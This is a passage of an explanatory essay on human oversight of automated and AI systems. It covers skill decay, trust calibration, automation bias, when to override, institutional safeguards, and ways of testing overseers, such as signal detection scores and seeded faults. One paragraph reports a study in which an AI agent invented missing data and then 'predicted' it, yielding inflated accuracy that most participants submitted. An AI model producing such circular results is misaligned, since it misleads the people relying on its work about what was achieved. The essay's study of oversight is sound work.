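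Scientific American reports that studies have found that relying on AI tools degrades the abilities of software engineers and physicians. Bainbridge's observation that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'" suggests how this could happen to a beginner. A beginning programmer who hunts for the cause of an error learns how the program works, including parts that turn out not to be the cause. If an assistant corrects the error, the program runs equally well, but the programmer may be no better prepared to fix the next error or check the assistant's work. To measure this, an experimenter has to compare people who learned with and without AI on a later test that all of them take unaided, because results obtained with the assistant's help measure what the person and the assistant can do together.

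*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then did unaided, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent.

The difference depends on only six doctors, and doctors vary a lot, so it is less precise than the 6,000 patients make it look. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' rates before AI ranged from 22 to 46 per cent. Three naturally careful people in one group could produce a gap of five points. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial detected more while the AI was on, but after it was removed their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the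 start.

The trainees' result still shows that AI assistance need not prevent learning. A marker that appears while a trainee is searching shows her at once what she has overlooked, but she still moves the camera, looks and decides. When an assistant writes a whole program, the learner neither attempts the task nor makes her own mistakes. The risk to a learner therefore probably depends less on whether she uses AI than on whether she tries the task before seeing the AI's answer.

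### Must an overseer be able to do the job herself?

Losing a skill matters only if the overseer needs it. Someone who could never repair a lift can still see that it is stuck and switch it off. If oversight requires only recognising a failure and reaching a safe state, employers can train overseers to do that without maintaining their other skills. This is the only option where a machine outperforms every human. Nobody could take over from a fuel-injector pump, for example, and requiring overseers to match the machines they watch would leave the most capable machines without overseers.

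Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, also argue that losing some skills can be acceptable. When a tool reliably finds polyps, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

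But those abilities can include most of what the original job required. To notice that the AI has missed a polyp, a doctor has to find the polyp herself. If she had lost the ability to spot polyps, she could still reject a marker on healthy tissue, because the marker would show her where to look, but she would not notice the polyps the AI missed. In searching tasks like this one, noticing what the machine missed takes nearly the same skill as doing the task.

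Reaching a safe state can be just as demanding. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that people can shut down from those they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in the air. All 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study recognised that something was wrong with their airspeed, but that alone did not help them fly without a reliable reading, which they still had to do.

The skills an overseer needs therefore depend on whether stopping is safe and whether a person can recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. Both are true of a lift or a conveyor belt, so its overseer needs only to notice trouble and press the stop button. Bainbridge would even make the shutdown automatic wherever it is simple and cheap. In colonoscopy, the doctor can safely pause but needs the full skill of detection to know that anything is wrong. An airline crew has no safe way to stop and may face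 faults that only a skilled pilot would understand, so it must be able to diagnose faults and fly manually.

Many plants fall somewhere between the lift and the airliner. An overseer there may only have to hold the process steady for a few minutes while a specialist works out the cause. Bainbridge describes operators "buying time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. This division of labour is sensible if the specialist is nearby and stays in practice. She concludes that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

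### Keeping skills in use

The most direct remedy is to do some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support manual practice only indirectly, because they compared different pilots and did not give anyone extra practice.

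Practice has to exercise the skill that is fading. Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably doesn't keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows them what to do. Flying this way also gives them no practice in diagnosing problems. The results suggest that pilots most need to practice navigating without the computer and resolving conflicts between instruments.

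Organisations can also discourage practice without meaning to. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. If an airline encourages manual flying but questions pilots about each small deviation, they will probably do very little of it. The airline could instead treat small deviations as part of learning when they occur during declared practice in good weather.

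Doctors could practise with the AI switched off, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, but this may harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital switches the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients. If the trials are right, doctors will miss adenomas in about eight patients that they would have found with the AI. Suppose also that the AI is unavailable for another 50 patients, and that practice prevents a six-point loss of skill. The practice would then prevent missed adenomas in three patients. On these figures it does more harm than good, unless it also helps doctors catch more of what the AI misses when it is on. If AI does not improve detection in everyday use, as many observational studies have reported, switching it off does no harm.

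Simulators let people practise, and fail, without harming anyone. Not all of them need to be expensive. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that still pictures were enough for some kinds of fault detection. Training people to react quickly and accurately requires a highly realistic simulator, and training them on faults that develop over time requires one that changes over time.

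The benefits of simulator training can last for months. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a 2025 review, describes a trial that assigned 15 novices to simulator training in keyhole surgery or to no training. The trained group did better. Five months later, their simulator scores had slipped slightly, but their performance in a real operation on a pig had not.

How often people need to practise depends on the skill. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (2023) reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway management declines four to six months after training, and skill in keyhole surgery after six to eight months. Skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts at least a year. An annual refresher would therefore suit catheter insertion but come too late for the other skills. Most of the evidence comes from novices and recent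 graduates, so experienced staff may keep their skills longer.

Preparing people for surprises in a simulator is hard, because nobody can program a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. Her point may explain why pilots in the 747 study who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults. Instructors could vary the faults and keep them secret until they occur.

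Rotation gives people real work instead of simulated work. An airline could move long-haul pilots to short routes for part of the year, where they would land more often, but it might have to keep each pilot qualified on two types of aircraft. A plant could rotate its overseers through start-ups and maintenance at lower cost, if people still do those by hand. The argument for rotation relies mostly on the general value of recent practice. Like scheduled manual work, rotation offers little practice with the unusual failures for which overseers most need their diagnostic skills, because these rarely occur during ordinary flights and start-ups.

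Casner and colleagues also suggest more active monitoring, which requires no extra flights or equipment. Airlines already expect crews to do a rough calculation to check the point where the computer plans to start a descent. A pilot who does the calculation before looking at the computer's answer practises navigation on every flight. The researchers question how long people can keep this up with a system that seldom fails, and a pilot who keeps finding the computer right has an understandable reason to stop.

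## Should an overseer trust the machine or distrust it?

A pilot who stops checking a computer because it has always been right trusts it, and that may be a sensible use of her attention. If the computer later makes an error and she misses it, people will say she trusted it too much. They could mean any of three things, each needing a different remedy: she thought too highly of the computer, she checked it too seldom, or she had too little confidence in her own navigation to overrule it.

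### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

Many researchers follow Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) in defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is what a person does, such as leaving an autopilot on or accepting a recommendation.

A record of how often people use a system or approve its recommendations is weak evidence of trust. A driver may trust her car's parking system but park by hand because switching the system on takes longer. A clerk may think his software is poor but approve everything it recommends because he has a quota to meet. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, warn that researchers who use such records may be measuring only reliance.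 People's stated opinions can mislead too. Lee and See cite evidence that people reject automated aids more often than human ones, even though they say they prefer the automated ones.

Self-confidence here means a person's belief that she could do the task well without the machine. It affects reliance because someone who switches the machine off has to do the task herself.

### Choosing between manual and automatic control

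In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice using a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. Participants could leave parts of the work to automatic controllers or do them by hand. In one experiment, a pump failed during a single trial on one day and during every trial on another. Participants rated the plant's predictability and dependability, and their trust and faith in it, on a ten-point scale.

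After a brief fault, trust fell and then took several trials to recover. Lee and See describe the effect as exponential, so it is largest right after the fault and then fades. If a fault lowers trust by four points and half of the remaining loss disappears with each trial, the operator's trust two trials later is still one point below its level before the fault, although the pump has worked perfectly since. When a fault was permanent, trust kept falling until people understood the fault and learned to work around it.

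In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on four experiments with the plant, Lee (1992) tested whether trust and self-confidence together explain whether people choose manual or automatic control. People with little trust in the controllers and high confidence in themselves tended to take manual control, while those with high trust and low self-confidence tended to leave the controllers on. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. The model also held up in another experiment with different faults.

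In simplified form, the finding is that people compare how much they trust the machine with how much they trust themselves. An operator who rates the controller at 6 and herself at 5 leaves it on. If a fault lowers her rating of the controller to 4, she takes over. A colleague who also rates the controller at 4 leaves it on because he rates himself at 3.

The fit is impressive, but some of it comes from the personal biases. People's use of a controller may also shape their trust in it, not just the other way round. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See point out that a small difference in first impressions can therefore grow. One person switches the controller on, sees it work and trusts it more, while another never tries it and has no reason to change her mind.

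Self-confidence can also be wrong. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. The airline pilots in Gillen's study who overrated their manual flying might likewise be too quick to take over. A doctor who suspects her skills have faded might make the opposite mistake and accept advice she ought to question, even though the software giving it is no more accurate than before.

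### What calibrated trust requires

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the term "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it when it would help. They also use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, much as Bainbridge described. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) write that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

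Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds this leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. But an overseer can be right about a machine on average and still rely on it badly. Suppose software reads 99 per cent of adults' scans correctly but only 80 per cent of children's, and one scan in ten is a child's. Its overall accuracy is about 97 per cent. A radiologist who expects that accuracy on every scan will check the adults' scans slightly too much and the children's far too little.

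To avoid this, she needs trust that has what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Trust has high resolution if it changes appreciably when the machine's capability does. It is specific if it applies to a particular function, or to the machine's state at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. For an overseer, whether to trust the machine in general therefore matters less than whether to trust it with the case in front of her.

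People can achieve some of this. In the pasteurisation plant, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But trust can also depend on features that have little to do with accuracy. Dekarske and colleagues had people search a hidden grid alongside software agents that reported all, half or a fifth of the targets they found. In an earlier analysis, trust rose with the share an agent reported, but also with how easy its search path was to follow, so an agent that searches row by row can look competent even when it reports only a fifth of the targets it finds.

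### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is monitoring a machine less than its failures warrant. In its best-known demonstration, a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks and detected its failures poorly. In a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all the failures. Later experiments also found poor detection among experienced pilots and when faults were rare, which addresses possible objections that the 1993 participants were novices or that the failures they faced were unrealistically frequent.

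The contrast suggests that competing work contributes a lot to complacency, and that a person's character may contribute less. Singh and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation in general. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high for complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. An employer who used such a questionnaire to screen out complacent overseers might reject the better ones.

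Moray's more basic objection was that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If an engine display fails once in 1,000 hours, a pilot who watches it constantly is neglecting something else. The best schedule of checks balances the attention each check takes against the likelihood and consequences of a failure, and a pilot who follows it will still miss some failures. A researcher must work out how often a pilot should have looked before calling her complacent. The argument is not an excuse for a pilot whose employer gave her so many tasks that no schedule could be safe.

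Unlike a complacent radiologist, who barely looks at the scan, one with automation bias may look closely and still let the software's answer outweigh what she sees. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a 2023 experiment on this bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Researchers had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications presented as coming from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

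This is strong evidence that expertise does not protect people from bad advice, but it does not show that the advice does more harm than good. That also depends on how often the software is right and how often its correct advice prevents an error the radiologist would have made. Suppose wrong advice turns 40 of every 100 correct readings into errors, and right advice corrects an error in 10 of every 100 readings. Advice that is right nine times in ten would then prevent 90 errors in 1,000 readings and cause at most 40.

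Bias is harder to establish outside the laboratory. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. They may have deferred to it or reached the same view themselves. Finding out which would require looking at the cases the tool got wrong.

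### When people reject good advice

Too little trust is just as well documented as too much. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that both lay people and experts may prefer a human forecast to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In other experiments, lay people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports that this preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's advice and their own judgement, or had expertise in forecasting. We would expect this from Lee and Moray's finding, since people with more confidence in themselves should rely less on the machine.

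Visible errors are especially damaging to trust. People tend to judge a machine by its worst behaviour, and if it starts out unreliable, they continue to trust it less after it improves. Those who expect perfection may abandon a machine once they see it fail. In one study, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. This is reasonable, because an operator can subtract ten degrees from a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high, but she can't correct one that is wrong by two degrees in either direction at random. Abandoning a machine after one error makes sense only if the alternative is better, and an overseer who remembers the machine's errors more vividly than her own will tend to misjudge whether it is.

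### When is a suspicion worth acting on?

Even an overseer with good judgement will often be wrong when she objects. Suppose a machine errs in 1 case in 100, and she suspects 80 per cent of its errors and 5 per cent of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, she will suspect 80 of the 100 errors and 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Only 80 of her 575 suspicions, about 14 per cent, will be right.

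Her suspicion is still informative, because 14 per cent of the outputs she suspects are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of all outputs. Most of her suspicions are mistaken only because correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to 1.

Whether she should override the machine depends on the costs. Count a needless override as one unit, and suppose a missed error costs *r* units. If a suspicion is right with probability *p*, overriding saves *p* × *r* on average and wastes 1 − *p*. It therefore pays when

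*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and she should act on her suspicions. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and she should let the output stand, even though her judgement is equally good in both cases.

Her third option is to investigate. Suppose a second look, using different evidence, confirms 80 per cent of her correct suspicions and 5 per cent of her mistaken ones, and costs a fifth of a unit. She would then override 64 errors and about 25 correct outputs, so about 72 per cent of her overrides would be right.

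| What she does | Total cost if a missed error costs 10 | Total cost if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 1,000 | 500 |
| Overrides whenever she is suspicious | 695 | 595 |
| Takes a second look and overrides if it confirms the suspicion | 500 | 320 |

The second look does best in both columns, which suggests that an overseer who suspects an error should check before overriding. A second look requires time and evidence that the first look did not use. An overseer who has neither must choose between the first two rows. The table also assumes that she always replaces an error with the right answer. If she is sometimes wrong, overriding becomes less attractive, so she needs to calibrate her confidence in herself as much as her trust in the machine.

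The threshold depends on costs alone, but the value of a suspicion depends on the machine. If the machine improves until it errs only once in 1,000 cases, and her judgement stays the same, fewer than 2 per cent of her suspicions will be right. Overriding on suspicion would then pay only if a missed error cost more than 62 times as much as a needless override. She should demand more evidence before she overrides a better machine, which is different from no longer looking for it. (Signal detection theory separates these two things, how well a person tells errors from correct outputs and how readily she objects.)

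The same calculation explains why people ignore alarms. At the same fault rate, an alarm that catches 80 per cent of faults and sounds in 5 per cent of normal cases would be false six times out of seven. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and observe that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. An operator who learns to silence the alarm is responding to its frequent false alarms, but she will also silence it when there is a fault.

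Designers can make alarms sound more urgent. Lee and See cite a study in which urgency made people comply more, even with warnings that were often false. This is useful if the fault is catastrophic and the response causes little disruption. Otherwise, operators ignore fewer alarms but intervene needlessly more often, because a more urgent-sounding alarm is no more likely to be true. Displaying the reading that set off the alarm would help more, since the operator could then check the alarm herself.

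### What improves calibration, and what only raises trust

The measures that improve calibration mostly help people tell when the machine is likely to be wrong. Training air traffic controllers on how a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate. When pilots knew that a display's predictions of other aircraft's movements were only partly reliable, they divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. In another experiment, participants gave more weight to reliable sources when brightness showed how reliable each source was. The EDPS recommends confidence scores for a similar reason, but the scores help only if they are accurate, because a high score on a wrong answer could make automation bias worse.

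Occasionally doing the task by hand also helps overseers detect failures. In one simulated flight, participants monitored an automated engine display while they steered and managed fuel. Taking over the engine monitoring for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. This is a small intervention compared with the manual practice that preserves flying skills, but the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last over years on the job.

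An overseer can learn most about a machine by testing it where a mistake would do little harm. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, imagines software that warns a plant operator to replace a pump. The operator keeps a spare ready, ignores the warning and waits to see whether the pump fails. If she had replaced it at once, she would not have learned whether the warning was right. She could also raise the warning's threshold and check whether it would still have caught past failures. Nobody should run a live test like this on a reactor's emergency cooling, but past records or a simulator can sometimes replace it.

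Other measures raise trust without making that trust more accurate. More realistic images increased people's trust in, and reliance on, a system that pointed out targets. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. How credible people find a website depends partly on its response speed and photographs, which have no obvious connection with whether its information is true.

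Explanations can help or harm in the same way. Herrmann considers them indispensable, because a driver who sees her car parking badly needs to know whether a camera is dirty or the software has misread a clean image. She can check that kind of explanation. But a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong diagnosis may only make it more persuasive. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of correct outputs from 80 to 90 per cent and acceptance of wrong ones from 40 to 60 per cent. People then accept more correct outputs but catch a third fewer errors. An organisation that measures only acceptance or users' satisfaction would count this explanation as a success.

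Besides its vagueness, another weakness of the AI Act's rule on making overseers aware of automation bias is how responsibility for reducing the bias is divided between providers and deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division asymmetric. It matters because the provider can design the display, but the deployer sets the caseload and the time an overseer has for each case.

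### Should the institution be distrustful instead?

Since overseers fail in both directions, one can also design the organisation around them on the assumption that they will. Laux proposes this, borrowing from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democracy because it builds in distrust of those who govern, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux applies the idea to people who oversee AI, mainly in public bodies, and derives six principles:

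- justification, which includes testing whether overseers can actually do the job
- periodic mandates, such as rotating auditors so that they do not come to depend on one client
- collective decisions
- limits on the powers of each oversight institution
- accountability, through appeals and possibly liability
- transparency about how oversight works and how well overseers perform

The machine has an overseer because it may fail. Laux adds the other safeguards because the overseer may also fail, through incompetence or bad incentives. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the EU expects human oversight to help people trust AI. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted a system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. As Green worried, the public's trust is misplaced if that human cannot catch errors.

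The principles can conflict. Rotation keeps auditors independent but may move them on before they understand the system. The value of collective decisions also depends on how many people make them. The AI Act requires at least two people to verify an identification made by certain biometric systems, but Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for pooling judgements to improve accuracy. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but two people who disagree have no majority. Requiring both to agree guards against one corrupt or careless overseer, so the rule makes more sense as a protection against bad incentives than as a way to improve judgement.

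One objection to this distrust is that supervising a machine requires some trust in it. Supervision means leaving the machine alone between checks, and a person with no trust would have to check everything. Checking 1,000 outputs at two minutes each would take her more than 33 hours. She also learns about the plant through sensors and displays, which are machines too. Herrmann argues more mildly that permanently suspicious users waste effort, take on extra work and make the whole system perform worse. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical.

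The objection is too sweeping. Total distrust defeats supervision only when the overseer can't check everything, as in most plants and vehicles. Someone who distrusts a calculator completely can still check its solution to an equation by substituting the answer back in. Supervision needs no trust in the machine where checking is complete and takes much less work than doing the task. Partial distrust can also make people more watchful. In the last of Lee's experiments, operators more often monitored the controllers they did not trust.

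In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee, of Arizona State University, think that the choice between trust and distrust leaves out how the machine behaves towards the person. In their view, trust develops as person and machine work together, so they want machines to have "responsivity", the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. A responsive machine has the resources for its task and reports when it lacks them. It detects when its human partner has missed a signal, makes clear who is doing what, keeps track of changing circumstances and puts shared goals first. On this view, more information about reliability will not be enough in complex work, because too much information can tire people until they leave the decision to the machine.

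This would help with problems that calibration does not address. An overseer may know exactly how reliable a machine is and still miss an important case, and a machine that detected this could alert her. But the account is at an early stage. Chiou and Lee drew up 15 criteria under five headings and began comparing them with the research literature, but they had not yet tested the resulting measure on people. Overseers may also trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants if it learns their preferences and prompts them at the right moment. And a machine that puts a commander's goals above its operator's when they conflict, as Chiou and Lee propose, may serve the organisation well but leave the operator with less control.

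Laux and the defenders of trust are mostly addressing different questions. Laux's distrust concerns the institution's design, whereas Herrmann's objection concerns the overseer's attitude. An airline can expect a captain to rely on her first officer and still test them both every year, without either being suspicious of the other. Similarly, an overseer should trust the machine as far as the case warrants, and her employer should assume that she will sometimes misjudge this.

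The two can still interfere with each other, since second reviewers and demands for justification can make overseers less careful or less willing to override. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the deployer make a more demanding assumption and treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

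## How can one test whether a person still has control?

Treating a system as if it decided by itself makes sense when nobody knows whether its overseer could correct it. The deployer can find out by testing the overseer, but its existing records won't help much. A plant that has run for a year without an accident may have a capable overseer, or it may have had no faults.

Counts of approvals and overrides don't show whether an overseer still has control, because they measure how often she performed it. Suppose software makes 2 errors in every 100 outputs and she overrides 2 in every 100. She may have overridden two correct outputs and let both errors through. A fall in overrides is also ambiguous, since the software may have improved or she may have stopped checking.

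A person has control if she would succeed in the situations that may arise, so an ideal test would put her in all of them. Because this is impossible, researchers often measure her awareness, trust and ability separately and infer from these what she would do.

### Measuring awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) requires a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks her questions, such as which valves are open, whether the tank is filling faster than it should, and whether it will overflow in the next five minutes. The experimenter then compares her answers with the simulator's records, which reveals mistakes such as believing that a closed valve is open. However, SAGAT tests what she has in mind, and a competent operator may not memorize some details because she knows where to find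 them on the screen.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks the operator questions while the work continues and the screens stay on, and times the answers. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator knew the fact or knew where to find it. But the question may also draw the operator's attention to something they had overlooked, and a slow answer may only mean that they were busy.

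In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which dates from 1990, people rate their own understanding of a situation, the attention it demands and the attention they can supply. The usual score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, so ratings of 5, 6 and 4 give 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. The ratings are easy to collect, but an operator who doesn't know that a valve is stuck may still give her understanding the highest rating.

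Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM. The two predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT more often detected differences between the displays or training programmes that researchers were comparing. Endsley invented SAGAT, so support from other researchers matters. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools and found little evidence on how well most of them work. SAGAT had some of the most extensive evidence of validity, though it was not always easy to use.

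Measuring awareness is harder when many people share a task. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon et al. looked for a way to measure it in military command systems, where poor awareness can contribute to deaths from friendly fire. They concluded that no valid and reliable method existed yet.

Even a perfect measure of awareness would not measure control, because an operator may know that a valve is stuck without knowing how to free it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

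### Measuring trust and ability

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. Dekarske and colleagues cut it to three statements, about whether the person knew the software agent's strategy, found it reliable and trusted it, so that they could repeat it after every search in their experiment and track changes in trust. They also rescaled each person's ratings between that person's lowest and highest, because people with the same level of trust may give different ratings.

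To tell from such scores whether trust is calibrated, the researcher must also know how reliable the machine was in the cases the person rated.

Stated trust can also be a poor guide to people's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company a data-analysis task and an AI agent. Those who said they trusted AI more were more confident in the result (correlation 0.68), but their work was no better. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. An employer who wants to know how an overseer relies on a machine should therefore observe her and count separately how often she accepts its correct and its wrong outputs.

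Researchers must also choose carefully what to measure when they test ability. When a driver takes over from an automated system, they measure how quickly she responds and how well she drives, such as how far the car strays from its lane or how close it comes to other vehicles. Airlines and hospitals can check skills periodically in simulators, but people may perform better when they know they are being examined than they do in routine work.

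In their study of office work with AI, Ma and colleagues added a check that employers could copy. After the main task, participants had to improve a flawed plan and evaluate a flawed analysis without any AI, so that the agent could not make up for what they missed.

The main task shows why finished work is poor evidence of ability. Participants had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent invented the missing information from the other data and then "predicted" it from the same data. For example, it might assume that people who attend few meetings have left, and then find that attending few meetings predicts leaving. The resulting accuracy of 90 per cent or more does not show that the model can predict who will leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted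 one with this kind of flaw.

Two designers handed in complete analyses but scored zero on questions about how their own models worked. The seven participants who understood their work best completed 30 per cent of the task on average, while the other eleven whose understanding could be scored completed 76 per cent. The sample is small, and a 30-minute limit forced people to choose between finishing and understanding. Under such pressure, though, an employer who judged overseers by their finished work would tend to prefer those who understood it less well.

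### Separating good judgement from readiness to object

Judging an overseer requires both her hit rate, *H* (the share of errors she catches), and her false-alarm rate, *F* (the share of correct outputs she rejects), because an overseer who rejects every output catches every error. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that outputs vary in how suspicious they look to her, that errors tend to look more suspicious than correct outputs, and that she rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. No threshold separates errors from correct outputs perfectly, because some correct outputs look suspicious and some errors do not.

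Signal detection theory describes an overseer's performance with two scores. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well she tells errors from correct outputs. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence she needs before she objects.

*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 80 per cent into 0.84 and 5 per cent into −1.64. An overseer with 80 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms therefore has a *d*′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and a *c* of 0.4. A positive *c* means she leans towards letting outputs pass.

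| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| More willing to object | 89% | 11% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Less willing to object | 60% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Worse at recognising errors | 67% | 11% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The overseers in the first three rows are equally good at telling errors from correct outputs, although their hit rates range from 60 to 89 per cent. The overseer in the last row catches more errors than the one above her, but she also raises many more false alarms and is worse at telling errors from correct outputs.

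Problems with the two scores need different remedies. If *c* is too high given the consequences of missed errors and needless overrides, the employer can change what happens to people who object. If *d*′ is low, encouraging the overseer to speak up will produce more false alarms along with the hits, and training won't help if the screen never shows the information she needs. For a low *d*′, Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, suggest checking whether the relevant information reaches the overseer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly.

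These scores can detect effects of AI advice that accuracy does not. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy and *d*′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower *c*, by 0.19 to 0.34, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from people working alone.

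A shift of 0.34 would raise the false-alarm rate of the overseer in the first row from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. If saying yes means accusing a suspect, about twice as many innocent people would be accused. People who knew more about the task had a higher *d*′ but no different *c*, which suggests that knowledge does not prevent the shift. However, the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result may not hold for professionals. They were also judging the words themselves, so measuring an overseer's *d*′ for the AI's errors would require a separate count.

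To calculate *d*′ at work, an employer needs enough wrong outputs and has to know which ones they were. If software errs once in 1,000 outputs and an overseer reviews 200 a day, she sees on average one error in a five-day week, and perhaps nobody ever learns which output it was.

### False bombs in real luggage

Employers can get around this by planting errors, called seeded faults, in a system's output to see whether the overseer notices and acts. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

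Airports have used threat image projection on a large scale to test screeners. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, someone searches the bag. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few projected threats must take extra training.

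Projection is also meant to improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute the extra misses to a shift in how people tend to respond, which would appear as a higher *c*. A screener who has seen 10,000 harmless bags needs stronger evidence to judge the next one dangerous. Frequent projected threats counteract this shift and give her feedback she would otherwise almost never get.

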